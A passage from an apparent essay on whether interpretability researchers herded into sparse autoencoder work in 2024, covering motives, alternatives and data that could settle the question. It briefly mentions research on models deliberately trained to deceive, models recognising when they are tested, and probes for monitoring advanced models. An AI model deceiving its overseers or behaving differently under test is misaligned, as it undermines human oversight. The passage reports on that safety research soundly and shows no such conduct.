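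The slow departure suggests that many researchers had their own reasons for working on SAEs. Marks, for example, had never expected a complete list of features, so its failure to appear gave him little reason to leave. But people may also have left slowly because they had half-finished projects or because SAE papers were still easy to publish. The DeepMind team, at least, did not stay for the rewards once it had doubts. It says it has a lot of freedom to choose its work, and moderators featured its negative results on the forum where it published them. A student with one unfinished SAE paper may have found it harder to leave.

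### What people might have done instead

Even if SAEs attracted too many people, the harm depends on what they would otherwise have worked on. After cutting back on SAE research, Google DeepMind turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. Much of this would have been difficult in early 2024. For instance, the team says models showed little sign of recognising tests before 2025.

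Herding more plausibly delayed work on simple probes. The DeepMind team was surprised by how well they worked, and thinks developers could use them to monitor advanced models cheaply. Researchers could have discovered this a year earlier. The team's own regret is narrower. It thinks it would have made much faster progress in 2024 if it had tested SAEs on practical tasks from the start. On that view, much of the waste came from measuring the wrong thing, and halving the number of people working on SAEs would have taught researchers little more if they had kept the same measures.

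Shared evidence is the most convincing explanation for why the first researchers took up dictionary learning, and easy results and free tools probably helped to keep later researchers working on it. Imitation very likely drew in more people in 2024, but we can't say how many. "Herding" is too strong a word for the whole episode, because some early researchers tested the method carefully and published results against it.

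Better data could still settle some of this. The MATS fellowship's applications would show what newcomers wanted to study before they had a mentor. Earlier papers by researchers who first published on SAEs in 2024 would show whether those researchers came from other alignment work or from outside the field. The ICLR conference makes rejected submissions public, so someone could check whether reviewers favoured SAE papers over other interpretability papers of similar quality. It is probably too late to find out what researchers privately expected of SAEs in early 2024, but someone could survey researchers now switching to neurons about what they expect to find.
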